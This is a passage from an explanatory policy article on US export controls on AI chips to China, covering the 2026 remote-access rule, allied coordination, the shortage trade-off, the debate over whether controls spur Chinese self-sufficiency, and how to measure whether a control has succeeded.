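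The November 2026 rule on remote access applies when a data centre gives Chinese-headquartered and similar companies access to more than 12 million TPP. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, published by The Vanguard USA, cites TechCrunch's calculation that this is about 750 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so Chinese companies would need more than 1,300 unlinked sites to keep the roughly one million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated they rent abroad without triggering the rule.

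This control can take effect very quickly, because a data centre can end a customer's access in a day. Existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. BIS threatens to restrict future supplies to those that miss the deadline, which will matter most to companies that want to keep growing. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content. Because it regulates the export of chips, it also seems to leave out chips in data centres inside the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would address that gap more directly by controlling access itself.

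Allied governments could reduce buying ahead of new export controls by starting the controls on the same day and ending existing licences at once. The MATCH Act would put pressure on them to align, but any deadline in a public law would also let buyers know how long they have. BIS can already avoid this by sending a letter to a named company, as it did in 2023 and 2025 to stop Nvidia's sales immediately. Allies without a similar power could privately promise to refuse new licences while they prepare their rules.

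A trigger would tighten the control automatically when the other country's output passed a stated level. This would avoid the delay while governments debate a response, which was about ten months for the A800. If output doubles every year and the data are already six months old, a ten-month debate would let output reach two and a half times its measured level before the control tightened. But officials would have to trust the output figure. A limit of 40,000 advanced wafers a month would have taken effect in early 2026 on SemiAnalysis's capacity figures, whereas Nikkei's sources put output at less than half that level. Deliveries of machines and memory would make better triggers than finished chips, because suppliers can count them and they come before the chips are finished.

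### Exports during a shortage

CNAS argues that in a shortage every chip sold to China is one fewer for the United States and its allies. Even an older chip uses wafers, memory and packaging that could have gone into a newer one. When H200 sales to China stalled in March 2026, Nvidia moved the production capacity reserved for them to its Vera Rubin chips, which American companies had already ordered.

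The January 2026 rule tried to address this concern by requiring exporters to certify that sales to China would not divert manufacturing capacity from American customers. CNAS doubts that any company could credibly promise this while all AI chips draw on the same scarce inputs.

The argument is strongest for memory and packaging. It is weaker for logic dies, because TSMC makes the H200's on an older process than Rubin's and would have to convert the line to switch from one to the other. A sale from existing stock uses no new capacity, although an American buyer might still have wanted the chip. If American companies lack buildings with power, as many did in 2025, a chip kept at home may sit in storage. But chips were the main constraint in 2026, so most of the trade-off was real.

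CNAS does not extend the argument to allies. American companies build most of the foreign data centres that receive these chips, and blocking them could make power the tightest constraint again.

### Delay or self-sufficiency

Critics say the controls push China to replace what it cannot buy. The law professor Angela Zhang, quoted by CSIS, argues that by limiting China's access to chips the United States "inadvertently spurred its innovation". DeepSeek, for example, designed its methods around the H800's slow connections. Jensen Huang called the controls a failure in 2025 and pointed to Nvidia's falling share of the Chinese market. Nvidia had an interest in selling more, but its share did fall, and Huawei gained customers who had previously preferred Nvidia. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi in February 2025 that he was less worried about the controls than before. He said he was leading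 a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed for over 70% self-sufficiency in chips by 2028.

Supporters reply that China had decided on self-sufficiency long before the 2022 controls. Beijing set up its national chip fund in 2014, and CSIS describes a later policy, also from before the controls, that gave government bodies three years to remove foreign technology. Chinese companies were also already trying to make AI more efficient, as all developers do. According to CSIS, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in July 2024 that his company had enough money and that the chip bans were holding it back. He estimated that the restrictions meant using two to four times the computing power for the same result.

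Huawei's experience in 2020 is stronger evidence than either side's statements. Huawei had a 7-nanometre AI chip ready for production at TSMC when American controls cut off its access, and CSIS judges that Huawei had been about to challenge Nvidia in China. Huawei later went to great trouble to obtain TSMC dies through front companies, which it probably would not have done if Chinese fabs could have made substitutes.

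The critics' best answer is that the controls increased demand for Chinese chips. The state was already funding the industry before 2022, but private Chinese companies had little reason to accept worse chips until the controls limited their access to American ones. Their orders now pay for better software, higher yields and new plant. Some people therefore favour limited sales to keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware. CNAS replies that chips alone do not create lasting dependence and that Beijing will fund its own industry anyway. China's reluctance to approve imports of the H20 and H200 supports CNAS's view.

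The evidence favours supporters of export controls until about 2028 but is inconclusive after that. SMIC's advanced production lines are nearly full, with about fifteen chip designers competing for them, so extra Nvidia chips would displace little Chinese production this year. Almost all of those chips would add to China's compute. Over five or ten years, however, losing sales to Nvidia could slow Chinese investment.

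### What would count as success

A control can cost a country imports and still leave it with more compute later. The net effect is:

Compute denied = imports prevented − extra domestic output that the control caused

Suppose a control prevents imports of a million H100-equivalents a year, but also leads domestic producers to make an extra 100,000 in the first year, with that extra output doubling annually. In the fifth year the extra output reaches 1.6 million, more than the imports prevented that year. By the end of the sixth it totals 6.3 million, against six million of prevented imports. The crossover comes later if imports would have grown without the control. A government would call this control a success over three years but might not over ten.

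Officials should state in advance whether they want to hold China below a fixed amount of computing capacity, keep it a certain distance behind, or delay it until a particular year. They also need an estimate of what would have happened without the controls. DeepSeek says it trained V3, the basis of its R1 model, on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell when it shipped them, so a good Chinese model does not show that the controls failed. Slow growth in Huawei's output doesn't prove that they worked, because poor yields would have caused some of the slowness even without controls.

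Two of the recent controls will soon be testable. If the HBM rule works, Huawei's production of chips that need foreign memory should drop sharply in 2027, after its stockpile runs out. If production doesn't drop, Huawei either has more memory than outsiders think or is still getting it from abroad. The remote-access rule can be judged by how much compute Chinese companies still rent in South-East Asia after February 2027, and whether they have replaced what they no longer rent with chips at home.
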